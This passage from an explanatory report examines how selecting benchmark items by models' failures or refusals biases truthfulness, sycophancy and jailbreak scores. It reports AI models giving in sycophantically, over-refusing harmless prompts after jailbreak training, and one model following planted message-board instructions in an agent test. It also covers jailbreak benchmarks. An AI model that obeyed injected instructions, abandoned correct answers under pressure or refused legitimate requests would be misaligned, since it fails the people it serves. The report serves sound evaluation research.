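A model that can answer without seeing the question may be using clues of this kind, or it may have worked out what the question was. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases by showing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the options from TruthfulQA, then asking them to choose one and guess the question. The models chose correctly on 83% of the items. After removing the items where the guess matched the real question, Balepur and colleagues counted only 6% as having a shortcut.

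This is an important qualification to the earlier results, because a model that reconstructs the question still has to answer it correctly. But a correct guess at the question doesn't prove that the model didn't use the wording of the options, so 6% may be too low. The shortcuts also don't seem to have inflated ordinary scores much, since models given the questions averaged 60% on the items with shortcuts and 78% on the others.

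Balepur and colleagues also had AI judges check each item against 19 rules educators use for writing exam questions, such as avoiding unclear wording and implausible wrong answers. About 97% of the TruthfulQA items they examined broke at least two rules. Ten models averaged 77% on these items and 93% on the few others. Flawed wording may therefore make models miss some questions, as well as helping them get others right.

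Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, warn against attributing such a gap to the flaws. The cleaner items may be easier or cover different subjects, and the judges that found the flaws also make mistakes. A better test would be to repair the items and run the same models again. But when Balepur and colleagues asked three AI models to repair TruthfulQA items, 64% to 68% of the rewritten versions still broke at least two rules, and more than half contained a new error.

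Faults in the answer options affect every model that takes the multiple-choice version of the test, but they do not affect results on the free-text version. The filter affects both versions because it determined which questions are in the benchmark, but its measurable penalty falls mainly on GPT-3. Correcting the options would therefore not remove that penalty, and replacing the filtered questions would leave many of the clues in the options.

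### Scores since 2021

Newer models no longer show the low scores and inverse scaling of 2021. In a later version of their paper, Lin and colleagues reported that among newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, larger models again scored higher on the multiple-choice test, though the improvement with size was slow. Their simple extrapolation suggested that even a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for people, but they expected faster progress in practice. By January 2025, according to Evans and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the two-option version, and inverse scaling had disappeared even among models with only general pretraining.

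The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested averaged about 77% on TruthfulQA. Most date from 2025, but they differ greatly in strength. Across all 12 benchmarks in the audit, GPT-5 averaged 88% and the small Gemini 2.5 Lite 53%, so we can infer little about the best models from the TruthfulQA average. Prior exposure to the test does not seem to have helped the models much. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the items online, and the models scored slightly lower on these than on the rest (76% versus 78%). But as Moore and Diana note, an item's presence online does not prove that a given model trained on it.

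The most capable models now tend to get the highest scores, which raises the question of whether TruthfulQA still measures truthfulness or mainly general ability. Evans and colleagues say that scores depend on both, since a model must have learned the facts and must also give them instead of popular myths. They report that pretrained models score substantially below chat models that do equally well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Chat training therefore appears to raise scores in a way that general ability does not explain. Some of this gain could come from a habit of denial or caution, which the scoring and the wording of the options both reward. But a model that had learned none of the facts could not come close to human performance on the two-option test by using the known clues alone.

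## Which other safety benchmarks select items by how models behaved?

TruthfulQA names its reference model and reports separate scores for questions that were not tested on that model. Few of the benchmarks below do both. To judge how selection may have affected a score, a reader needs to know which models were used to select items, whether items were kept because those models failed or because they succeeded, whether the same models or their successors were later scored, and whether results are reported on an unfiltered sample.

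### SimpleQA and its verified edition

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests whether a model can answer short factual questions and whether it declines when it doesn't know. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had trainers write questions and check the answers of four OpenAI models. If none of the four answers was wrong, the trainer had to write a new question. All four models were versions of GPT-4 for most of the project, but GPT-3.5 replaced one of them near the end, which made the questions slightly easier. A second trainer answered each question independently, and only questions on which the two trainers agreed could enter the final set of 4,326.

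This is a mild filter, because a question can stay even if three of the four models get it right. Suppose one model had given all four answers to each question, and its chance of answering correctly was spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Keeping only the questions it failed at least once would lower its expected score on a rerun from 50% to about 42%, while keeping only those it failed all four times would lower it to about 17%.

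GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models, which were not used to select the questions, to check that the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and gave no answer to 35.0%, so the questions are hard for other models too. But this doesn't show how much the selection lowered GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o might have led by more on questions that had not been tested on related models, but SimpleQA has no such questions for comparison because they all went through the same selection.

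Most answers are dates, names, numbers or places, so a model gains little just by departing from an old answer. Declining to answer doesn't count as correct either. Wei and colleagues found that wrong answers are less stable than right ones. They asked models the same question 100 times, and a model's most common answer was more likely to be right the more often the model gave it. A small change to a model should therefore be more likely to change its wrong answers than its right ones, as with the compressed models described earlier, but few of the new answers are likely to be correct.

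In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They work at Google, whose Gemini models are among those they tested. They removed near-duplicates, such as most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources conflicted. They also filtered the set again using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that all three models had answered wrongly, and they finally discarded 73 questions that all three had answered correctly.

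The table gives F-scores, which combine the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with its accuracy on the questions it attempts.

| Model | Link to the panel | F-score on the verified edition | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Member | 34.9 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Same family as a member | 28.3 | −4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Same family as a member | 18.7 | −4.4 |
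| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same family as a member | 55.6 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same family as a member | 28.2 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | Same developer as a member | 52.3 | +1.8 |
| o4-mini | Same developer as a member | 23.4 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | None | 33.3 | +1.4 |

Haas and colleagues tested 13 models. Only the first three in the table fell by a statistically significant amount, and only o4-mini rose significantly. They give no cause for the falls, but a selection penalty would fit. The other ten models gained about 0.8 points on average, which would put the penalty at 4 to 5 points. However, the Gemini 2.5 models also belong to the same model family as a panel member, and none of them changed significantly. The new mix of topics may have hurt the Claude models for reasons unrelated to selection. The two Claude models declined about 65% of the questions, but this does not explain their falls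 by itself, because GPT-5 mini declined 60% and gained 1.1 points.

GPT-4o answered 34.4% of the last 1,000 questions correctly, and adding back the 73 discarded in the final step would raise this to about 39%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score also fell by 2.8 points in that step, about as much as expected if it had known all 73 answers. So much of GPT-4o's loss comes from the removal of easy questions, which lowers the score of any model that could answer them.

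The second round of filtering may also have raised the share of faulty questions. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the original questions had faults. Haas and colleagues first favoured questions that their panel failed, then checked 1,218 of those for ambiguity and conflicting sources and removed 145 (12%). The two checks used different standards, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

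### Keeping the selecting models out of the ranking

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a group of factuality tests from Google, includes a test of facts that a model must recall without searching. Its builders kept only questions that five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had all failed. They used open-weight models for this filter to avoid penalizing the models in the ranking, which would all be commercial.

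Gemini 2.5 Pro still influenced the selection. It used a search tool to give each question a provisional answer, and only questions whose answer was supported by a Wikipedia page in the search results were kept for review. Three people then checked each remaining question. The Wikipedia filter keeps questions that Gemini answered successfully by searching, so it could favour Gemini models if the facts they find by searching resemble the ones they remember. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second of 15 models on this test, behind Gemini 3 Pro.

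Two groups of questions in the leaderboard's web search test were selected partly for Gemini's failure to answer them. For one group, question writers had to confirm that Gemini 1.5 could not answer their questions. For the other, the builders removed any question that Gemini answered correctly with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked thirteenth of 15 by accuracy on this test, though Gemini 3 Pro came first. The contrast with Gemini 2.5 Pro's second place on the recall test proves little, because a model can be better at remembering facts than at searching for them. The builders did not filter a third group, two-step questions from Wikipedia, against any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank on that group alone would be more informative, but the main results combine all the groups.

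### OpenAI's own test sets

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. In its documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI states that it built its main test of forbidden content around cases its existing models were not yet handling ideally. The same statement appears in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also used this wording for GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to the GPT-5.1 addendum, the test items are typically very long conversations whose earlier turns contain undesired behaviour from past models. A new model therefore has to recover from an older model's mistake.

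In each card, OpenAI compares the new model with its predecessors on these tests. If OpenAI built a test from the immediate predecessor's failures, the comparison shows which of those failures the new model has fixed but can miss many of the new ones it has introduced, and part of any gain comes from the selection. The comparison is fairer if the failures came from an older model. OpenAI doesn't say in the cards which models supplied the failures or what share of items began as failures. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it adds that datasets change over time but doesn't say whether it adds recent failures before each release. Readers therefore can't calculate from the cards how much of a gain comes from the selection.

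The scores show that the main test contains more than the listed models' failures. In the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1 Thinking responded acceptably in 89% of cases, averaged over nine categories, compared with 94% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking and 92% for GPT-5.5. Because these models all responded acceptably in most cases, a different model could score lower, and the extremism score did fall from 100% to 92.5% with GPT-5.5.

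GPT-5.5's score on hate also fell, from 94% to 87%. OpenAI traced this score to requests to translate text with forbidden content. Its policies allow such translations, but the grader had marked them as failures, which has the same effect as an error in the answer key.

OpenAI also compared results on its selected tests with live use by measuring how often undesired responses occurred in real conversations during a trial of GPT-5.1 with some of its users. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the selected test but better in live use, with high statistical confidence. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the test and slightly better in live use, though the live difference could be due to chance.

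In both cases the selected test made the new model look worse, whereas a test built from its predecessor's failures should have made it look better. For GPT-5.1 Instant, a plausible explanation is that its predecessor was the October 2025 version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had just improved in these areas, so the failures in the test probably came from earlier models. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version in every category.

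OpenAI now also reports results on conversations that it did not select for difficulty. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took anonymised conversations that broadly represented recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially violate the harassment policy. On the test that OpenAI did select for difficulty, the model failed 18% of the harassment cases.

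OpenAI calls this method experimental. When it had GPT-5.4 Thinking write new replies to conversations from that model's traffic, the estimated rates sometimes differed from the rates in the original replies. The model was the same, so the procedure caused the differences.

Another test consists only of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it tended to make more claims in each response. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also measured how often a model repeats the specific error that a user flagged. This measures little more than departure from the earlier response, since a model passes even if it replaces the flagged error with a new one. The other measure, whether the response contains any error, is better because it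 counts the new error. Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. Neither measure can show whether a new model makes mistakes in conversations that earlier models handled well.

The Astra card includes a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model past its safety training, that automated attackers created to work on past GPT models. OpenAI writes that the lower scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. These prompts test whether Astra has learned to resist more than the attacks it trained on, but they don't remove the earlier models' disadvantage.

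A second jailbreak test is fairer because the attackers adapt to each model's replies and so look for that model's own weaknesses. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, which suggests that at least part of its gain is real.

Selection can also happen while developers design a test. In one test for the Astra card, an AI agent finds a message board with instructions to act improperly. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to elicit bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. The card does not say which model OpenAI observed while revising the test. If it was Sol, the revisions produced some of the gap between the two models.

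OpenAI also simulated Astra working on its employees' coding tasks, a broader sample of ordinary work. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The two tests cover different behaviour, so their results need not match, but the simulation is better evidence that Astra improved in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day as the card, reports that Astra responds more safely than Sol to challenging requests. It leaves out the card's warning that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly.

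### Prompts that work on development models

A jailbreak benchmark can also keep the models used for selection separate from those it scores. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) used existing automated methods to turn 200 harmful requests into a pool of jailbreak prompts. They then tried the prompts on four small open "development models" (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2) and kept those that worked on as many of the four as possible. In the main experiment, they tested the resulting benchmarks on ten other models.

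The table compares ways of choosing prompts from the pool. The last column shows how many pairs of tested models had benchmark scores far enough apart that their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

| Prompts chosen | Average success on the ten models | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 |
| Most successful overall | 81.8% | 32 of 45 |
| Most successful for each harmful request | 73.3% | 38 of 45 |
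| A combination of the last two rules | 80.3% | 34 of 45 |

Prompts that worked on the development models therefore tended to work on other models too. Choosing the most successful prompts raised the success rate by almost 29 points over choosing at random, which would be hard to explain if the selection had found only quirks of four small models. The random choice is a useful baseline, but it was already partly filtered because the automated methods had used the development models to create the pool.

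The hardest set was worse at distinguishing models and covered only 77.5% of the original harmful requests. Choosing the best prompts for each request kept all the requests and distinguished only one fewer pair of models than random choice. So a set can stay hard for held-out models and still distinguish between them, depending on how the builders choose the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of significant bias, which is some evidence against a large effect. But some of the models they tested were newer or larger versions of the development models, and even their wider study included only 13 models. With so few models, a penalty of a few points on these related models, like those Li measured for panel members, would be hard to distinguish from real differences in safety.

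The risk is greater for a researcher who fine-tunes one of the four development models and then scores it on this benchmark. The unmodified model fails many of the prompts by construction, and the grader records only whether an attack succeeded. Training that left the model confused or incoherent could therefore appear to improve its resistance to misuse. To check, the researcher could rerun the selection, which is largely automated, with other development models and see whether the gain remains.

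### Questions that models refused

*JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese test of medical safety, selected questions that some models had handled safely. Five models wrote 3,350 harmful questions based on the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and a large Qwen3 model then responded to them, and the benchmark kept the 1,935 that at least two of the five refused. It expanded these into longer conversations and scored 22 models from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest. The 22 included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and relatives of GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.

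If *JMedEthicBench* scored a panel member on the same responses used in the vote, the member's own vote could only help it. Li's result for panels that keep failures is the reverse. The actual advantage is probably weaker, because the scored conversations differ from the original questions and are much harder to refuse.

Belonging to a panel family did not guarantee a high score. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9.0 throughout the conversations, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini stayed between 8.0 and 9.0, but two smaller Qwen3 models averaged only 5.6 and 6.4. These scores cannot rule out a small advantage for models from panel families, and the 22 models include none from DeepSeek, the fifth family on the panel.

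Keeping only items that a model handled safely has the opposite effect from keeping only its mistakes. A changed version of the model can lose points but not gain any, so almost any change looks harmful. This matters for a main finding of *JMedEthicBench*, that medical training makes models less safe. Its clearest evidence comes from two Qwen3 models that another developer trained further on medical material. The smaller scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for its original, and the larger scored 4.85, compared with 6.40.

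Selection might have added to these falls, but probably not much. The panel included a different Qwen3 model, and refusals by any two families were enough to keep a question. The original Qwen3 models also scored low enough to leave plenty of room for gains.

Some of the 1,415 rejected questions may have been harmless. Others may have been harmful questions that most of the panel answered, which are the ones a safety test most needs. The builders identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot answer", which cannot separate the two kinds. If medical experts picked out the harmful questions, testing all 22 models on them would show whether the panel families keep their lead on questions that were not selected by their refusals.

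## Can a model score well just by disagreeing or refusing?

The most direct test would be to make the reference model of a filtered safety benchmark worse on purpose. A researcher could fine-tune one copy to contradict its former answers, another to reject whatever users claim, and a third to change its answers at random. Scoring the copies on both the items the filter kept and those it discarded would show how much the benchmark rewards a model merely for differing from the reference model.

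Some of the results are predictable. Suppose that a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, starts from 1,000 claims, half of them true. The reference model must accept or reject each claim, and it accepts 475 of the 500 true ones but also 200 of the 500 false ones. The filter keeps only the 225 claims the model got wrong, and 200 of these are false.

| Changed model | Filtered benchmark | All 1,000 claims |
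|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 77.5% |
| Reverses every former answer | 100% | 22.5% |
| Rejects every claim | 89% | 50% |
| Changes 30% of its answers at random | 30% | 61% |
| Accepts every claim | 11% | 50% |

Rejecting everything and accepting everything do equally badly on the full pool, but on the filtered benchmark they score 89% and 11%, respectively. The reference model's mistakes are mostly items it wrongly accepted, so a model that always rejects gets most of the filtered benchmark right. A model trained to disagree regardless of the truth is called a contrarian fine-tune.

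No published study seems to have run this experiment on a safety benchmark. Bartolo and colleagues came close to the random version when they retrained a model with new random seeds, but they were studying reading comprehension. The other evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from tests that weren't filtered against the models being evaluated, and it shows how models trained to resist or refuse behave on the kinds of items a filter would discard.

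*Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2024) describes fine-tuning the open models Llama 3 and Mistral on questions whose answers were random strings of 32 characters. Llama 3 learned the strings almost perfectly, but performance on ordinary questions, such as those in TruthfulQA, hardly changed. So training does not always raise a TruthfulQA score. But Lin and colleagues filtered TruthfulQA against GPT-3, so Llama 3 and Mistral already answered some of its questions correctly and could score lower by changing those answers. Memorising strings may also have changed few of their other answers.

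### Models that resist the user

A typical sycophancy test presents a false claim or a baseless objection and checks whether the model gives in. Because the user is always wrong, a model that always disagrees passes every item. The test can reveal over-correction, which means replacing a fault with its opposite, only if the user is sometimes right.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, using 1,000 cases in which models had first answered a question wrongly. They added a user message that suggested the correct answer but expressed doubt about it, then counted how often the model accepted the correction. The table gives the range across three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. The middle column comes from a separate test in which the question itself contains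 a false claim.

| Method | Right despite a false claim | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7–12% | not reported |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 4–9% | 60.9–75.2% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement | 20–24% | 27.4–46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 28–37% | 35.9–50.2% |
| SMART, the team's own method | 43–50% | 64.8–79.6% |

Fine-tuning on disagreement made the models better at resisting false claims, but they then accepted fewer than half of the valid corrections. Beigi and colleagues do not report how many corrections the models accepted before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of this resistance to valid corrections came from the training. The nearest thing to a baseline is the original model prompted to reason step by step, though such reasoning may itself make a model more likely to accept suggestions.

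SMART rewards a model for each step of reasoning that makes it more certain of the correct answer. It did better than fine-tuning on both measures, so a model can learn to resist false claims without becoming contrary.

The 1,000 cases are also a collection of models' mistakes, but a model that always disagrees with the user does badly on them because passing requires adopting the answer the user suggests. A test built from mistakes therefore does not reward every kind of departure, and the kind it rewards depends on what counts as a right answer.

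*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, August 2026) uses the same questions to measure both unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a right answer because the user objects, and rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. The questions came from TruthfulQA and three other datasets, covering obscure facts, fact-checking and arithmetic. After the model's first answer, the researchers either suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, or supplied a reference note supporting the right answer.

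Before any training, two Llama models and a Gemma model gave up between 50% and 74% of their right answers under pressure, while Qwen3-8B gave up 17%. All four corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers when given the note. That fell to between 40% and 56% when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model to keep its right answers under pressure. The Llama and Gemma models yielded less in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but got worse at updating in nine. The largest loss was on the fact-checking questions, where the larger Llama model yielded 33 points less often but also updated on a reference note 54 points less often. A benchmark made from the cases in which the original model had given in would have shown only the improvement.

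The count of nine includes some small losses, one only 1.2 points. On the obscure facts, the larger Llama model yielded 42 points less often and updated about 10 points more often. For Qwen3-8B, the training failed altogether, and yielding rose on all four datasets. Training for both goals at once reduced the conflict, but Ma and colleagues still count a trade-off in 7 of 16 combinations. They also found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may be why changing one without the other is hard.

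The pattern also appears in much stronger models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and varied its source. In half of the cases, the model's original answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, so Opus would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone. But Opus adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, while Sonnet adopted 98%.

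Neither Opus nor Sonnet was good at telling which suggestions to adopt. A model that always knew the truth would adopt exactly half of the suggestions from each source, while one that could only judge the source should adopt most suggestions from trustworthy sources and few from the user. Opus rarely changed its answer and Sonnet changed it readily, but the source made only a modest difference to either.

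Shapira and colleagues point out that models may differ simply in how strongly they hold their first answers, so they also compared each model with itself before and after applying measures to reduce sycophancy. These were instructions about how to treat the user's opinions and, for two open models, adjustments to internal activity. After these measures, the models adopted fewer suggestions from the trusted source as well as from the user. The two decreases had a correlation of 0.87 among four leading commercial models and 0.90 among the open ones, where 1 would mean they moved in perfect proportion.

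A model can also become contrary without any special training. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions from debate websites, adding a hint that the answer was either yes or no. Their measure is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more often a model answers yes after a yes hint than after a no hint. A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model answered yes ten times as often after a yes hint.

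Five of the models had positive averages, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06 overall and −0.35 when the user sounded certain. The second figure means that Haiku answered yes less than half as often when the user pushed for yes as when the user pushed for no. Bhalla and Gligorić then had the models consider how they would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user sounded certain, but it made Haiku somewhat more contrary.

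These questions have no agreed answers, so a model loses no accuracy by disagreeing. A test that only counted how often a model gives in would rate Haiku above a model that ignores the hint. *SWAY* avoids this because its best score is zero, not the lowest possible score. Its abstract also reports that the method left the models responsive to genuine evidence, so the trade-off that Ma and colleagues saw is common but avoidable.

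### Models that refuse

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) came close to building such a model in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, while trying to make two small Llama models resist jailbreaks. They ran 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times each and had three automatic judges vote on whether each response was harmful. They kept the prompts that sometimes, but not always, produced harmful responses. They then fine-tuned each model on the half of these that succeeded most often, paired with the model's own safe responses.

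They also trained a control on an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts, using the model's own replies as targets. Their fourth version alternated the jailbreaks with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, such as role-play requests with an innocent purpose. In the table, "harmful" is the share of jailbreaks in a separate test set that worked, and "refused" is the share of harmless lookalikes from the same collection that the model refused.

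| Training | Harmful, 8B model | Refused, 8B model | Harmful, 3B model | Refused, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |

Training on jailbreaks nearly eliminated harmful responses, but both models also refused most harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. They refused 32% and 55% of plainly harmless prompts, up from about 5%. The controls' refusal rates on plain prompts hardly changed, so the increase came from the jailbreak training rather than from fine-tuning in general. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

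If a test contained equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes and counted both kinds of mistake equally, the untrained 8B model would be wrong on 17% of the items and the jailbreak-trained version on 43%. For the 3B model, the figures would be 17% and 46%. It is reasonable to treat a harmful response as worse than a needless refusal, but for the 8B model it would have to be about six and a half times as bad before the training made the model better overall.

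The control for the 3B model is the best available evidence on whether irrelevant training can raise a safety score. Its training had nothing to do with jailbreaks, yet the jailbreak success rate fell from 20.1% to 11.8%, more than two fifths of the drop produced by the real training. On another set of harmful requests, the same control's share of harmful responses rose from 8.0% to 10.6%, and the 8B control got slightly worse on both measures. Irrelevant training can therefore move a safety score by several points in either direction. A benchmark built from the model's own failures would have counted only the improvements.

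Of the 5,000 prompts, 2,388 produced harmful responses from the 8B model in some but not all of the 64 attempts, and only five did so in every attempt. About half of the 2,388 produced harmful responses less than a tenth of the time. A filter that tried each prompt only once would therefore keep some prompts that would not produce a harmful response on a rerun.

### Pushing answers away from a worse model

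Some methods steer a model away from a worse model during text generation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token), and a decoding method uses these probabilities to choose one. Contrastive decoding favours the words whose probabilities most exceed those assigned by a weaker model.

For example, a strong model completing a sentence about the capital of Washington state might give Seattle a probability of 40% and Olympia 30%. A weak model might also give Seattle 40%, because Seattle is the state's best-known city, but give Olympia only 5%. Olympia is then six times as likely in the strong model as in the weak one, while Seattle is equally likely in both, so the method chooses Olympia. Because rare words can have large ratios by accident, the method considers only words to which the strong model gives a reasonable probability, for instance at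 least a tenth of the probability of its first choice.

The worse model can take several forms. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023) compares a model's final layer with one of its earlier layers, where the model has not finished processing the text. *DHI* (Guo et al., 2026) describes Induce-then-Contrast Decoding, which trains a copy of the model to state falsehoods and then steers the original away from that copy.

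Chuang and colleagues tested two forms on TruthfulQA with the 2023 LLaMA models. The table shows the change from ordinary decoding in percentage points. "Refused" is the share of questions where the model replied that it had no comment, and the last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Contrast with | Model size | True | Refused | True and informative | Arithmetic |
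|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 13 billion | +16.5 | +13.6 | +12.0 | −7.6 |
| Smaller model | 33 billion | +19.0 | +24.6 | +5.0 | −5.4 |
| Smaller model | 65 billion | +24.8 | +25.5 | +8.6 | −7.2 |
| Earlier layer | 13 billion | +10.0 | −4.6 | +12.2 | +1.3 |
| Earlier layer | 33 billion | −6.1 | −29.9 | +17.4 | +1.7 |
| Earlier layer | 65 billion | +4.1 | −14.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |

Pushing away from a smaller model produced the larger gains in truth, but refusals rose by about as much and arithmetic got worse. Pushing away from an earlier layer made the models refuse less. For the 33-billion-parameter model, this lowered the truth score but raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 17 points. It also brought small improvements in arithmetic and on StrategyQA, a test of reasoning about everyday facts. So of these two ways of departing from a worse model, the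 one with the larger gains in truth was less useful.

The gains from earlier layers did not extend to every later model. *DeCoRe* (2024) reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which refused 44% of TruthfulQA's questions under ordinary decoding. Its scores are the share of answers that were true and informative among the questions the model did not refuse. The paper notes that these scores are not directly comparable across methods, because each method answered a different set of questions. Multiplying each score by the share of questions answered gives a score over all questions. By this calculation, the model gave true and informative answers to 34% of questions with ordinary decoding and to between 32% and 33% with DoLa.

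The clearest case of scores rising merely because answers shifted in one direction comes from models that answer questions about images. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined methods that compare a model's answer with the one it gives under worse conditions, such as when noise obscures the image. These methods had become popular because they improved scores on POPE, a test that asks, for example, whether a picture contains a chair, and where the right answer is yes for half of the questions.

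Yin and colleagues found that the methods mainly made models answer yes more often. On one set of photographs, the model LLaVA answered yes only 39% of the time and was right 87.1% of the time. These figures imply that in over 90% of its mistakes, it wrongly answered no. Contrasting with the noisy image raised its share of yes answers to 46% and its accuracy to 88.6%. On a harder set, LLaVA already answered yes too often. The same method raised its share of yes answers from 54% to 63%, and its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

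The method lowered LLaVA's overall accuracy, but it would still have looked like an improvement on a benchmark made from LLaVA's mistakes on the harder set. Wrong "no" answers fell from about 7.6% of all answers to 4.4%, so the method must have corrected at least a sixth of LLaVA's mistakes. LLaVA would have scored zero on that benchmark, and the altered version at least 17%.

Yin and colleagues also tried two changes that don't help the model see the image better. One added an instruction to answer yes if possible, and the other switched the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close. On the first set, these raised LLaVA's accuracy to 87.6% and 89.6% respectively, and the second change beat the method it imitated. On other tests, the contrastive methods made results worse when the model always chose its most likely answer. For example, the share of image descriptions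 that mentioned an absent object rose from 21.6% to 25.4%.

Part of the published gains came from the rule that excludes improbable words. Many earlier evaluations let the model choose its answer partly at random, and this rule removes most of that randomness. When Yin and colleagues applied the rule without any contrast, LLaVA's accuracy on the harder set rose from 75.1% to 76.3%, compared with 76.4% for the full method. On an easier set, the rule accounted for only 1.6 of the 2.8 points gained, so their conclusion that it explains nearly all of the gains is somewhat too strong.

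### Why direction matters

If departure alone raised scores, a random disturbance should work about as well as a deliberate one. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, compared the two on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B. They found the parts of the model whose activity best distinguished true from false answers, and shifted that activity as the model wrote. They also tried shifts in random directions, tuning the strength of each kind separately.

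Randomly shifting LLaMA-7B's internal activity changed its combined score for truth and informativeness from 30.5% to 31.2%. Shifting it from the average activity for false answers towards the average for true ones raised the score to 42.3%. The random shift changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text much less, so it was a smaller departure from the original model. But its score came from the best strength found for a random shift, so a stronger one presumably did not help. LLaMA-7B already answered some questions correctly, and a random shift could make those answers wrong, so the result is only weak evidence of what a random shift would do to GPT-3, the reference model.

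The direction linked to truth also helped on tests the researchers had not used to find it, raising accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions that people had typed into Google and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. *DeCoRe* later tested the same technique on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it reduced refusals from 44% to 25%. By the calculation used above for DoLa, it raised the share of all questions with true and informative answers from 34% to 59%. Some of this gain may be specific to TruthfulQA, because the technique learns its direction from that benchmark's questions.

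Shifting a model further in a useful direction can raise its truth score but make its answers worse. Li and colleagues tried a cruder way of choosing which parts of LLaMA-7B to shift, and it changed the model's predictions on web text about seven times as much as a gentler version did. The cruder version's answers were true 55% of the time, compared with 45% for the gentler one, but its combined score was lower, at 39% compared with 42%.

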